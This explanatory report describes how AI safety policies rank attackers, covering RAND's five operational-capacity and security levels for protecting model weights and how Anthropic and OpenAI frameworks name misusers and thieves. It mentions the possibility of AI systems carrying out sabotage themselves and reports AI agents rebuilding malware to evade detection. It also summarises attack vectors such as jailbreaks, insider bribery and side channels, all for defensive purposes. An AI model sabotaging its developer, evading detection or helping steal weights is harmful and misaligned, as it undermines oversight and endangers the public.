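# Ranking attackers by resources and expertise in AI safeguard standards

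## Why do AI safeguard standards rank attackers at all?

An AI safeguard standard sets out how well a developer must protect an AI model against people who would misuse or steal it. These standards include company policies, laws and proposals from research organisations. Many of them set the level of protection by describing the attackers the model should withstand, such as hobbyists, organised criminals or a foreign government's hackers. An attacker tier groups attackers by what they can bring to an attack, such as money, people, skill, time and infrastructure. The choice of tier largely determines what the developer has to build and pay for.

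### Model weights and how people reach a model

A large AI model is a network of simple processing units. Training improves the network's outputs by adjusting the strength of the connections between units, and each strength is a number called a weight. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes initial training runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a very large file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

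RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, explained why such a file attracts thieves. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief avoids the training bill and pays only the running costs. The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Refusals trained into the model offer little protection. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, judged that further training could almost certainly remove them for under 1 percent of the original training cost.

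Most people use a model without access to its weights, through a chat window or through software that calls an application programming interface (API). The model runs on machines the developer controls, so the developer can screen requests, keep logs and close accounts. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that after such a release the developer can no longer update the filters, monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. RAND saw no value in guarding copies of a model that is already public, so tiers for weight theft cover only models whose developers keep the weights private.

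Those developers need two kinds of protection. Misuse safeguards stop people with ordinary access from getting dangerous help, and security controls stop people from obtaining the weights. Anthropic introduced a stronger set of both in May 2025 under the name ASL-3. To prevent misuse, separate classifiers monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A bounty programme rewards outsiders for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs or methods that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. For security, Anthropic reported more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Another control limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so a large file takes longer to steal. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabits per second, copying out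 a two-terabyte file would take more than 18 days, which gives the developer time to notice.

Filters and weight security cannot replace each other, because someone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model without the filters, and a subscriber with a working jailbreak can misuse the model without stealing the weights.

### Three routes to harm

Misuse through the normal interface requires the least of an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator, whose methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage, using Claude to help run phishing campaigns and break into the accounts of Ukrainian and European officials. When a security product detected the operator's malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. None of this required the model's weights. Anthropic also found extortion gangs and a politically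 motivated hacker using Claude, so attackers of very different sizes use this route.

To steal a model's weights, an outsider has to break into the developer's network, find the file and copy it out. The public cases RAND could cite in 2024 were leaks. It counted at least one, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time permanently left its developer's control, and pointed to press reports about a model from Meta and another from the French company Mistral.

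Insiders, meaning employees, contractors and others with legitimate access, can misuse a model or steal from its developer, and they start from a better position than outsiders. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole trade secrets about the company's AI technology, though not model weights. A federal judge threw out part of his conviction in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge upheld the conviction for theft but acquitted him of espionage, after finding the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and the evidence of collusion with the Chinese government too thin. Ding has appealed, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His case shows why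 access complicates any ranking by resources, since his job put him close enough to the material to take it even with a feeble effort.

### From a dangerous ability to a named attacker

Many leading developers now publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The core is an if-then rule: if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer adds certain protections. To set such a rule, someone has to decide whom the protections should stop.

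Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the reasoning to be followed through one case.

1. The developer tests the model against a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Here the threshold is significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential.
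2. The developer names the attackers of concern. For this ability they are individuals and relatively small teams.
3. The developer chooses protections that would stop those attackers. Anthropic suggests restrictions that jailbreakers cannot reliably get around, quick detection of violations, and precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights.
4. The developer argues that the protections suffice, meaning that neither the product nor stolen weights would make such people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

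Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry. It promises to keep its own protections at least as robust as ASL-3, and expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry-wide standard. For more dangerous abilities, both the attackers of concern and the recommended safeguards change. If a model could replace the scarce specialists needed to design a new weapon, Anthropic worries about well-funded expert teams and asks for better filters and better security.

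Developers do not always follow the four steps in order. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections and applied them as a precaution. It could still specify that the protections were meant to defend against sophisticated attackers without state backing, which gave its engineers a target while the question about the model's capabilities was unresolved.

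Naming the attackers that safeguards should stop gives outsiders a common measure of security, and ranking those attackers lets a policy demand more protection as models become more dangerous. A developer could instead follow a checklist of good security practice, but RAND found that general cybersecurity frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. Two companies can then both claim robust security and mean very different things. RAND thought this was reasonable where a company is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being, but a problem where a failure would affect the rest of society.

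Ranking attackers on a single scale obscures how they differ in funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure. RAND accepted this simplification and warned that a prescriptive framework can draw attention away from the needs of a particular organisation.

Testing also depends on the attacker. Zhang asks whether an evaluator should count a model as dangerous when it succeeds within five attempts or within a hundred. The answer depends on how much time and money the attacker can spend, so an evaluator who doesn't specify an attacker still makes an assumption about both.

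### One model, three attackers

Suppose a model has crossed the weapons threshold, its developer keeps the weights private, and a student, a ransomware gang and an intelligence service each want the model's help.

The student opens an account and tries jailbreaks copied from the internet. The relevant defences are refusals, classifiers and account bans, which do not have to keep every fact secret. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably extract long chains of weapons-related help, rather than to block single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. If the student instead tries to steal the model's weights, perhaps with a guessed password or a well-known software flaw, ordinary measures such as multifactor authentication and regular updates will probably be enough.

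A ransomware gang can bypass the chat window by tricking an employee into giving up a login or by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor and defenders do not yet know about. Once the gang has copied the weights, the classifiers that stopped the student are irrelevant. RAND advises developers to assume that attackers of this kind already have some unexpected access. It recommends reducing the number of people and programs that can touch the weights, requiring staff to work through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and maintaining two independent layers of security so that a single flaw does not expose them.

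An intelligence service can use every method available to a criminal gang, and it can also bribe an employee, place its own candidate in a job, tamper with a supplier's equipment or read signals that leak from the hardware. RAND listed 38 ways to attack and asked experts how feasible each was for different attackers. Eight looked feasible for at least some leading state operations but infeasible for anyone less capable. Defences against attackers at this level include isolated storage for the model weights, hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data, and a ban on other devices near the machines. RAND cautioned that cost estimates can mislead here, because a state that has already built its tools pays little to use them again.

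Whether this model is "secure" therefore depends on who is attacking it. Good filters may be enough to stop the student but useless against the gang, and a network that keeps the gang out may still be open to the intelligence service. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below the middle of RAND's five-level scale, where a developer can keep out criminal groups but not skilled government hackers.

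### Whom to keep out, and who gains

Developers can use attacker tiers to decide whom to keep out and to identify who would become more dangerous with the model's help, and these two groups may differ. Uplift is how much having the model increases an attacker's chance of causing harm.

A model adds roughly *p × u* to an attacker's chance of causing harm, where *p* is the chance that the attacker obtains the model's dangerous help and *u* is the uplift that help would give. Misuse safeguards lower *p* for people with an account, and security controls lower it for people who would steal the weights. Greater resources make a theft more likely to succeed, but they may also shrink the uplift, because a group with its own specialists already knows much of what the model could teach.

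Some evidence suggests that novices have much to gain from AI models. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. Building a weapon takes much more than answering questions, so the trial measures only one part of uplift.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, drew a practical conclusion from the mismatch in its September 2025 framework, which Zhang quotes. It reasoned that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would probably gain most in weapons work are unlikely to threaten the weights as seriously as the criminal groups in the middle of RAND's scale. On that view, a model that mainly helps novices does not need protection against the most capable thieves. This argument holds only if capable thieves keep the weights to themselves. If a criminal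 group published them, novices could use the model without having to steal the weights.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic expected models to raise the danger from non-state attackers first, and left the added danger from states to later safety levels. But it aimed to secure model weights against both groups, so that non-state attackers would be unlikely to succeed at stealing them and states would be unable to do so without significant expense.

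Any estimate of uplift also depends on the baseline. In 2023, Anthropic measured uplift against what people could already do with resources such as search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' models because otherwise each developer could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to its rivals' models. Uplift also depends on the ability the model provides. Step-by-step weapons instruction may add little for a state that already has a weapons programme, but a model that automates the work of top research teams could strengthen even the best-resourced government. At that capability threshold, Anthropic's 2026 policy extends the concern to users backed by leading states and to the developer's own staff, including the chief executive.

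Ranking attackers entered AI policy quickly. Anthropic and other developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. That September, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set separate security goals for opportunistic, non-state and state attackers, with measures developed in consultation with the team writing a forthcoming RAND study. RAND announced the finished study in its newsletter of 30 May 2024, *One Way to Make AI More Secure*. According to Zhang, the AI Seoul Summit institutionalised frontier safety frameworks that same month. Such frameworks later became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

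## How does RAND's five-level scale of attackers work?

The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study RAND announced in May 2024. Sella Nevo and five co-authors wanted AI companies and governments to share an understanding of how much security a given set of measures provides, so they built two matching scales. Operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, ranks attacks by the resources behind them. Security levels, from SL1 to SL5, rank protection by the attacks it is enough to thwart, so SL3 is enough to thwart OC3 attacks.

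### Five sizes of operation

Each row of the table sets a rough upper limit, so an operation with eight experienced professionals and half a million dollars falls under OC3.

| Tier | People | Skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Prior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
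| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | None |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure for cyberattacks | None for outside groups; insiders have significant access but far fewer resources |
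| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in several professions, such as hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, plus state resources | Not specified |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Expertise years ahead of public knowledge in those professions | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, plus state resources | Access developed over decades |

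The budget covers one operation and excludes whatever the attacker already owns. Money per person rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and again from OC2 to OC3, but stays at $100,000 from OC3 to OC4. Compared with OC3, an OC4 operation has more people, a wider range of professions and the help of a state, which can offer its hackers legal cover and intercept communications for them. Money per person rises tenfold again at OC5.

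RAND ranks operations, so the same attacker can run operations in several tiers. An experienced hacker who uses the same attack on thousands of random targets is running an OC1 operation. A capable hacker group runs an OC2 operation when it spends little effort on a target, and an OC3 operation when it commits ten people for several months. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, which gives some idea of the volume.

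An AI company therefore can't determine how much protection it needs just from knowing which hostile government might attack it. SL4 security might stop that government's routine operations but fail once its leaders make the company a priority. Building a more valuable model can make the company a higher priority, even if the government's hackers have learned nothing new.

The names of the tiers are only examples, and where a name and a definition conflict, the definition applies. RAND describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum, and each tier includes everything the tiers below it can do. Insiders are in OC3 because robust defence against them takes about as much investment as defence against a crime syndicate. RAND's researchers still use the same wording. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect the design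 know-how behind AI models, reproduces the five definitions.

### From attackers to attacks

To decide what to defend, a company needs to know an attacker's methods as well as its budget. RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, each a distinct way of getting closer to the model weights, and sorted them into nine categories. It included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. It also accepted attacks that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, including several aimed at AI systems, and a few that had no public evidence but that several experts vouched for.

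The authors then estimated which tiers could carry out each attack. They interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and related fields. They collected first estimates, asked experts to correct the provisional scores and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the final scores reflect the authors' judgement of where opinion centred. They disregarded opinions that the historical record contradicted, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a tier that had already carried it out several times.

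Scores from 1 to 5 represent ranges of an attack's probability of success. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. Under RAND's rule, a defence against an attack first appears at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that attack. If OC1 and OC2 score 1 and OC3 scores 2, the defence first appears at SL3.

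The following table takes one attack from each category. The last column applies the rule to the scores.

| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defence enters at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Exploiting flaws that already have a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
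| Undermining the access control system (4) | Planting a deliberate weakness in a security product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | SL4 |
| Bypassing the security system (3) | Finding a less protected copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Distillation: training a new model on the target's answers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | SL3 |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Reading signals that leak from hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
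| Physical access (7) | Military takeover of a facility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |
| Supply chain (3) | Compromising equipment or services the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |

Of the 38 vectors, ten already score above 1 for amateurs. Five more become feasible at OC2, 14 at OC3, eight at OC4 and one at OC5. The largest increase comes at OC3, where attackers can bribe or extort employees, get into offices and listen in on communications. RAND writes that eight vectors are feasible only for OC4 or OC5, but by its own scores there are nine.

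### What the experts were estimating

RAND gave the experts the same situation to imagine so that their scores would be comparable. In this situation, a single operation attacks an average technology company with SL1 protection. If the attack is a way around a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the company has that defence too. The attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker reach the weights, even if the attacker needs several more steps to copy them.

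SL1 is meant to stop OC1 attackers, yet those attackers score 3 on three attacks against a company that already has SL1 protection: exploiting outdated software, tricking staff and using exposed passwords. This is partly because a score covers only one step of a theft, and an amateur who manages one step may fail at the next. A score is therefore not the chance that an attacker steals the weights. RAND also concedes that SL1 is reliable only against the most trivial attackers.

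Each score covers a single operation, but RAND points out that many attempts raise the chance that one will work. If ten groups try an attack independently, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. The attack still scores 1, so the rule requires no defence against it at that level.

A score also depends on whether the attacker would be willing to carry out the attack. Military takeover scores 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5. RAND considers such an attack fairly easy for states, but it would be enormously expensive and would probably provoke retaliation, so few operations would attempt it. If a government came to value a model enough to accept the expense and the risk of retaliation, the score would rise without any change in military strength.

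When a tier contains very different attackers, RAND's score for each attack reflects whoever in the tier is best at it. Most of the analysis of states assumes that a foreign government is stealing in secret. RAND warns that a company would find it much harder to defend itself if its own country's intelligence services used state power against domestic organisations.

### Outdated software: a basic attack

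When a software maker fixes a flaw, it publishes an update, or patch. Attackers can then use the flaw to break into any machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware broke into systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws that had become known between 2010 and 2012, and had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after the software maker had fixed it. Ready-made toolkits let people with very little expertise search for unpatched machines.

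The experts gave this attack a score of 3 for OC1, 4 for OC2 and OC3, and 5 for OC4 and OC5. Because the OC1 score is above 1, the defence has to start at SL1. At that level, the company installs updates on its devices within two weeks of release, or within a month if an update is difficult or risky.

The rule determines the level at which a defence starts, but not how strict it should become at higher levels. At SL2, RAND shortens the deadline for security updates to seven days on personal devices and 21 days on production systems, which run the company's products. The company also blocks any machine that misses the deadline. At SL3, the company has to install critical updates within two days on personal devices and seven days on production systems.

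Faster updates cannot stop an attacker with a zero-day, because no patch exists yet. Individual zero-days score 4 for OC3, and large supplies of them score 4 for OC4. At SL4, the company therefore runs stripped-down software on devices with sensitive access, so that attackers have fewer places to look for flaws.

### Leaking signals: an attack for states

An attacker can sometimes work out what electronic equipment is doing from its power use, radio emissions, sound or timing. Security specialists call this a side-channel attack, and TEMPEST is the usual name for the branch that deals with leaked emissions.

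American officials knew during the Second World War that equipment could leak secrets through its emissions. RAND describes a case in which the CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. More recently, researchers extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment that cost $3,000. Many experts doubt that anyone could leak a complete set of weights this way, because the file is so large and the signal carries data so slowly. A key is far smaller, and an attacker who has it can decrypt a stolen copy of the weights or log in as someone with access.

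Side-channel attacks score 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, though experts' opinions on them varied especially widely. An OC3 operation can easily afford $3,000 of equipment, so its low score cannot be due to price alone. The attacks may be difficult because they require skill or because it is hard to get close enough to the right machine.

Under the rule, defences begin at SL4, starting with the simplest. Machines that hold the weights are kept in rooms without untrusted devices, out of sight of windows and away from thin walls that border an untrusted space. At SL5 the company adds noise and delays to its external connections to make patterns harder to read. It also makes the model's computing time independent of the values of the weights, so that an attacker can't learn about them by timing the computation. The whole system needs protection equivalent to what the United States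 government requires for some of its most sensitive secrets.

### Where judgement replaced the rule

RAND used the scores to make a first arrangement, then adjusted it through repeated rounds with experts to account for how measures interact and for the need for a second defence when the first fails. RAND says the results do not follow directly from the scores, and comparing the two shows how far they can differ.

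RAND includes some defences at a lower security level than the rule requires. Direct physical access to machines first scores above 1 at OC3, but SL1 already includes guarded data centres, probably because cloud providers guard their buildings anyway, so the company has no extra work to do. RAND also introduces some defences later than the rule requires. A forgotten or badly protected copy of sensitive data scores 2 for amateurs, which suggests a defence at SL1, but RAND doesn't ask companies to prevent or search for stray copies of the weights until SL2.

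The gap is widest at the top. Military takeover is the only attack that first becomes feasible at OC5, so the rule alone would add little to SL5 beyond defences against soldiers. RAND's overview of SL5 lists 17 new measures, most of which strengthen protection against attacks that were already feasible at lower levels but that an OC5 operation is more likely to carry out. For instance, getting into a network with no internet connection scores 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5. The rule doesn't specify how much stronger the defence must be to account for that difference, so the contents of SL5 depend almost entirely on expert judgement.

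### What each level adds

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also put in place every measure in SL1 and SL2. The measures cover the model during training, research, internal use, public access through an API and installation at a customer's site.

**SL1** consists of basic security practices. The company encrypts the weights, records who opens them and requires multifactor authentication for sensitive accounts. It also runs commercial security software, which RAND considers safer at this stage than anything the company might develop itself. The security team may be one person.

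**SL2** is meant to stop professional attackers looking for an easy target. Much of it is good practice applied everywhere, since one neglected system can let such an attacker in. The company keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops. Staff confirm sensitive actions with a physical security key, which is harder to defeat by trickery than a code in a text message. Outside specialists test the defences, the security team sends fake phishing emails to find careless employees, and someone qualified is always on call. SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a company at this level.

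**SL3** adds defences against insiders and crime syndicates, mainly by restricting what people with legitimate access can do. In one arrangement that RAND suggests, researchers can run any program they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server returns at most 400 kilobytes of results an hour. Copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 285 years. A compressed or partial copy might still be useful to a thief, so RAND advises planning as if the file were at least ten times smaller. Copying a file one-tenth the size would still take more than 28 years.

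RAND also proposes that, at SL3, at most 100 people be allowed to use the restricted server, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Every six months, a company at this level screens the employees who have access. It hires an elite outside team to attack its systems and gives that team employee credentials to test what a dishonest employee could do. The company's own security team has at least two dozen people, or 5 percent of all staff if that is more.

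At **SL4** the company stops relying on software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, because a state may know flaws in both that nobody else has found. Every connection between the isolated weights and the outside passes through simple, specialised hardware that can forward requests to the model but cannot run other programs. Physical limits on the cables keep total yearly output below, for example, 5 percent of the size of the weights. This limit covers every way to reach the weights, while the SL3 limit covered only some.

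SL4 also changes how the company makes decisions. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience with the operations of capable states. It can veto product and network decisions, even when they matter commercially. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours for approval, so that an intruder who takes over several employees' computers cannot push a change through overnight. The company vets its investors in case one of them uses their influence to weaken security. RAND expected these measures to reduce productivity and convenience far more than those at lower levels.

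**SL5** requires keeping the weights off any outside network, except where the model has to serve users. No more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave the isolated network in a month. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody, however senior, works on the system alone. Executives and staff who handle sensitive material get personal protection because an attacker might threaten them. If someone loses an encryption key, the data can't be recovered, because any recovery method would also give an attacker a way in.

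Serving users at SL5 is harder, because a model that answers questions from the public needs some connection to them. RAND proposes a tamper-proof device that stores the weights and runs the model but has no function for releasing the weights. Banks of these devices would replace today's servers. RAND knew of no existing device like this and listed several unsolved design problems, such as how to share weights between chips during training.

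### SL5 was out of reach in 2024

RAND stated in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Companies would have to develop some of the measures first, and would probably need help from the national security community. RAND had left out ideas that required new research or whose feasibility was unknown, so it saw SL5 mainly as a very large engineering task, parts of which could take years to build.

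The definition of SL5 is also more cautious than the others. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system thwarts most top-priority operations. A company that completed every measure would therefore still have no assurance of keeping out a determined state.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later proposed a national programme to reach that level, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) began to turn it into a standard.

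### Neither a standard nor a compliance regime

Each security level has a definition and a benchmark. The definition describes a result, such as a system that can likely thwart crime syndicates. The benchmark lists the measures that experts considered the minimum for that result. A company that claims to be "at SL3" could mean either that it can likely stop such attackers or that it has completed the list.

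RAND says its benchmarks should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. It describes the lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it expected to correct them over time. It considered the measures specific to AI less reliable than most of the others because the field was so new.

The benchmarks are more useful as a warning that security is inadequate. A company may have good reasons to replace one measure with another that serves the same purpose, but if it consistently falls short of the SL3 list, it probably cannot stop OC3 attackers. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, because a thief who can bribe an employee doesn't need to defeat excellent software. RAND therefore advises companies to complete one level properly before they invest in the next, unless they need to move up several levels within a few years and must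 start early on the slowest measures.

RAND did not say which models need which level. A company can use the scale to estimate what it would take to stop a certain kind of operation, but the company or its government still has to decide which operations it must be able to stop.

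## Which attackers do company policies and laws name?

AI developers usually describe potential misusers by their education or skill, because they want to know whom the model would make dangerous. When the concern is theft of the model, they describe organisations, such as criminal gangs or state hacking programmes, because they want to know who could break in. Anthropic has named attackers of both kinds. OpenAI describes the people who would gain from its models but does not publicly rank the outsiders who might steal them. European and American laws largely let developers choose which attackers to guard against.

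### Anthropic's list for ASL-3 security

In October 2024 Anthropic clarified which attackers its ASL-3 security standard covered. They included hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. They also included state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target it, for example with a new chain of exploits or by compromising an insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new attacks using zero-day vulnerabilities. It expected testing to confirm that a model at this level would not make the excluded attackers meaningfully more dangerous. In May 2025 it also excluded sophisticated insiders.

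As on RAND's scale, the same government can therefore be in or out of scope depending on how much effort it puts into an attack. Anthropic's boundary falls near the top of OC3, but this match is approximate because Anthropic gives no headcount, budget or time limit for any group on its list.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It does not list which attackers are in or out of scope. Anthropic has promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but the promise allows the specifics to change. Readers have to consult a superseded version to find out which thieves Anthropic designed those protections to stop.

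Anthropic still labels its current protections with its safety levels. For future models, it found fixed lists of controls too rigid and prefers to specify what a developer should have to argue and which attackers the argument should address. Outside reviewers can then no longer check controls against a list, so the description of the attacker becomes one of the few fixed criteria for judging whether the argument succeeds.

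### Stronger attackers for more dangerous models

Anthropic's 2026 policy sets four capability thresholds. In the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, the attackers are individuals and small teams, while in the one for new chemical and biological weapons, the attacker is a stronger, well-resourced team. According to a footnote, such a team might have millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold for new weapons if it can replace the specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit from perhaps a few hundred people worldwide. The resulting weapon would have to be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

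Anthropic has changed its description of this attacker more than once. In March 2025 it introduced a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". The version in force in April 2026, which Zhang quotes, gave the example of moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic revised the threshold again in May.

These changes affect what a test must show. A state programme may already employ the specialists that a private team lacks, so the same model could help one far more than the other. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

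Anthropic names the strongest attackers at the threshold where AI can automate the work of top research teams. At that threshold, it recommends that developers show that no user, even one backed by a top-tier state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to cover both ordinary use of the product and use of stolen weights, and a separate argument has to cover malicious insiders.

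For both new weapons and automated research, Anthropic expects the required security to be "roughly in line with RAND SL4". That may be too low for the attacker Anthropic names, because SL4 covers only a leading state's standard operations, and a model that could automate AI research seems likely to be a top priority for a rival government. Anthropic ties the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, which leaves room for a higher level.

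Because of that condition, Anthropic's ranking depends on an attacker's obligations as well as its resources. Obligations are not part of RAND's scale. Under Anthropic's ranking, two developers that both follow an enforced set of safety rules would not need to treat each other as potential thieves, however capable they were.

The remaining threshold concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage themselves, with no human attacker. Anthropic asks developers to show that the model lacks either the ability or the inclination to do this.

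### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

Anthropic lists its own plans and its recommendations for the industry in separate columns. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It therefore promises only what it expects to achieve alone, and uses the recommendations to guide its planning and policy work.

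Anthropic's own plan is closest to the recommendation for known weapons, where the company expects its ASL-3 protections to be sufficient. The gap is wide for new weapons. The recommendation is security near SL4, but Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise governments on detecting and responding to such threats. ASL-3 was not meant to stop a state that targets the company.

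For AI that can automate research, Anthropic plans ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff. These plans do not commit Anthropic to keeping a leading state out. Anthropic writes that it cannot, on its own, guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

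Two circumstances would turn the recommendations into something closer to an obligation, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic had such a model, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.
- If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make that argument, it would match or exceed their protections, and delay until it did.

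Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either circumstance applies. Which attackers it has committed to stop therefore depends partly on what it can learn about its rivals.

Anthropic has also started preparing for stronger attackers on the misuse side. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as the hundreds of participants in the company's bounty programme combined. Anthropic hoped this would help it stay ahead of state-sponsored groups with large teams devoted to defeating its safeguards. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic can measure its performance against bounty participants more easily than against a loosely defined "state-sponsored"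 attacker, but beating those participants may not be enough to beat a state's team.

### OpenAI describes who would gain

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model that reaches Critical must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

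For biological and chemical weapons, the High level covers models that a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, could use to create a known threat, while the Critical level covers models that an expert could use to develop a highly dangerous new one. Zhang found that the framework also mentions terrorists, non-state actors, "unilateral actors" and professional hackers elsewhere, but gives no further detail about their resources.

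OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses three risk tiers and keeps much of this wording:

- **Biological and chemical weapons.** At Tier 1 the model gives experts minor help at most. At Tier 2 it gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. At Tier 3 it helps an expert create a new threat, or carries out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.
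- **Cyberattacks.** At Tier 1 the model may help with known methods of attack. At Tier 2 it gives small organisations a substantial increase in capability, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. At Tier 3 it finds and exploits zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack when someone gives it only a goal.

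At Tier 3 for cyberattacks, OpenAI no longer describes the attacker. If a user needs only to state a goal, a developer can infer little about the danger from the user's skill.

Nuclear and radiological weapons get less attention. OpenAI builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and points out that a nuclear weapon requires classified expertise, specialised equipment and fissile material. It concludes that nobody can fully study this threat outside a classified setting. Few people could obtain all three, but OpenAI does not describe who they might be.

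OpenAI's framework is much less specific about thieves. Its security section lists encryption, approval by several people, limits on the rate of access, staff screening and outside testing. The section has a separate entry for insiders, but OpenAI does not specify whether the protections should stop an amateur, a crime syndicate or a foreign intelligence service.

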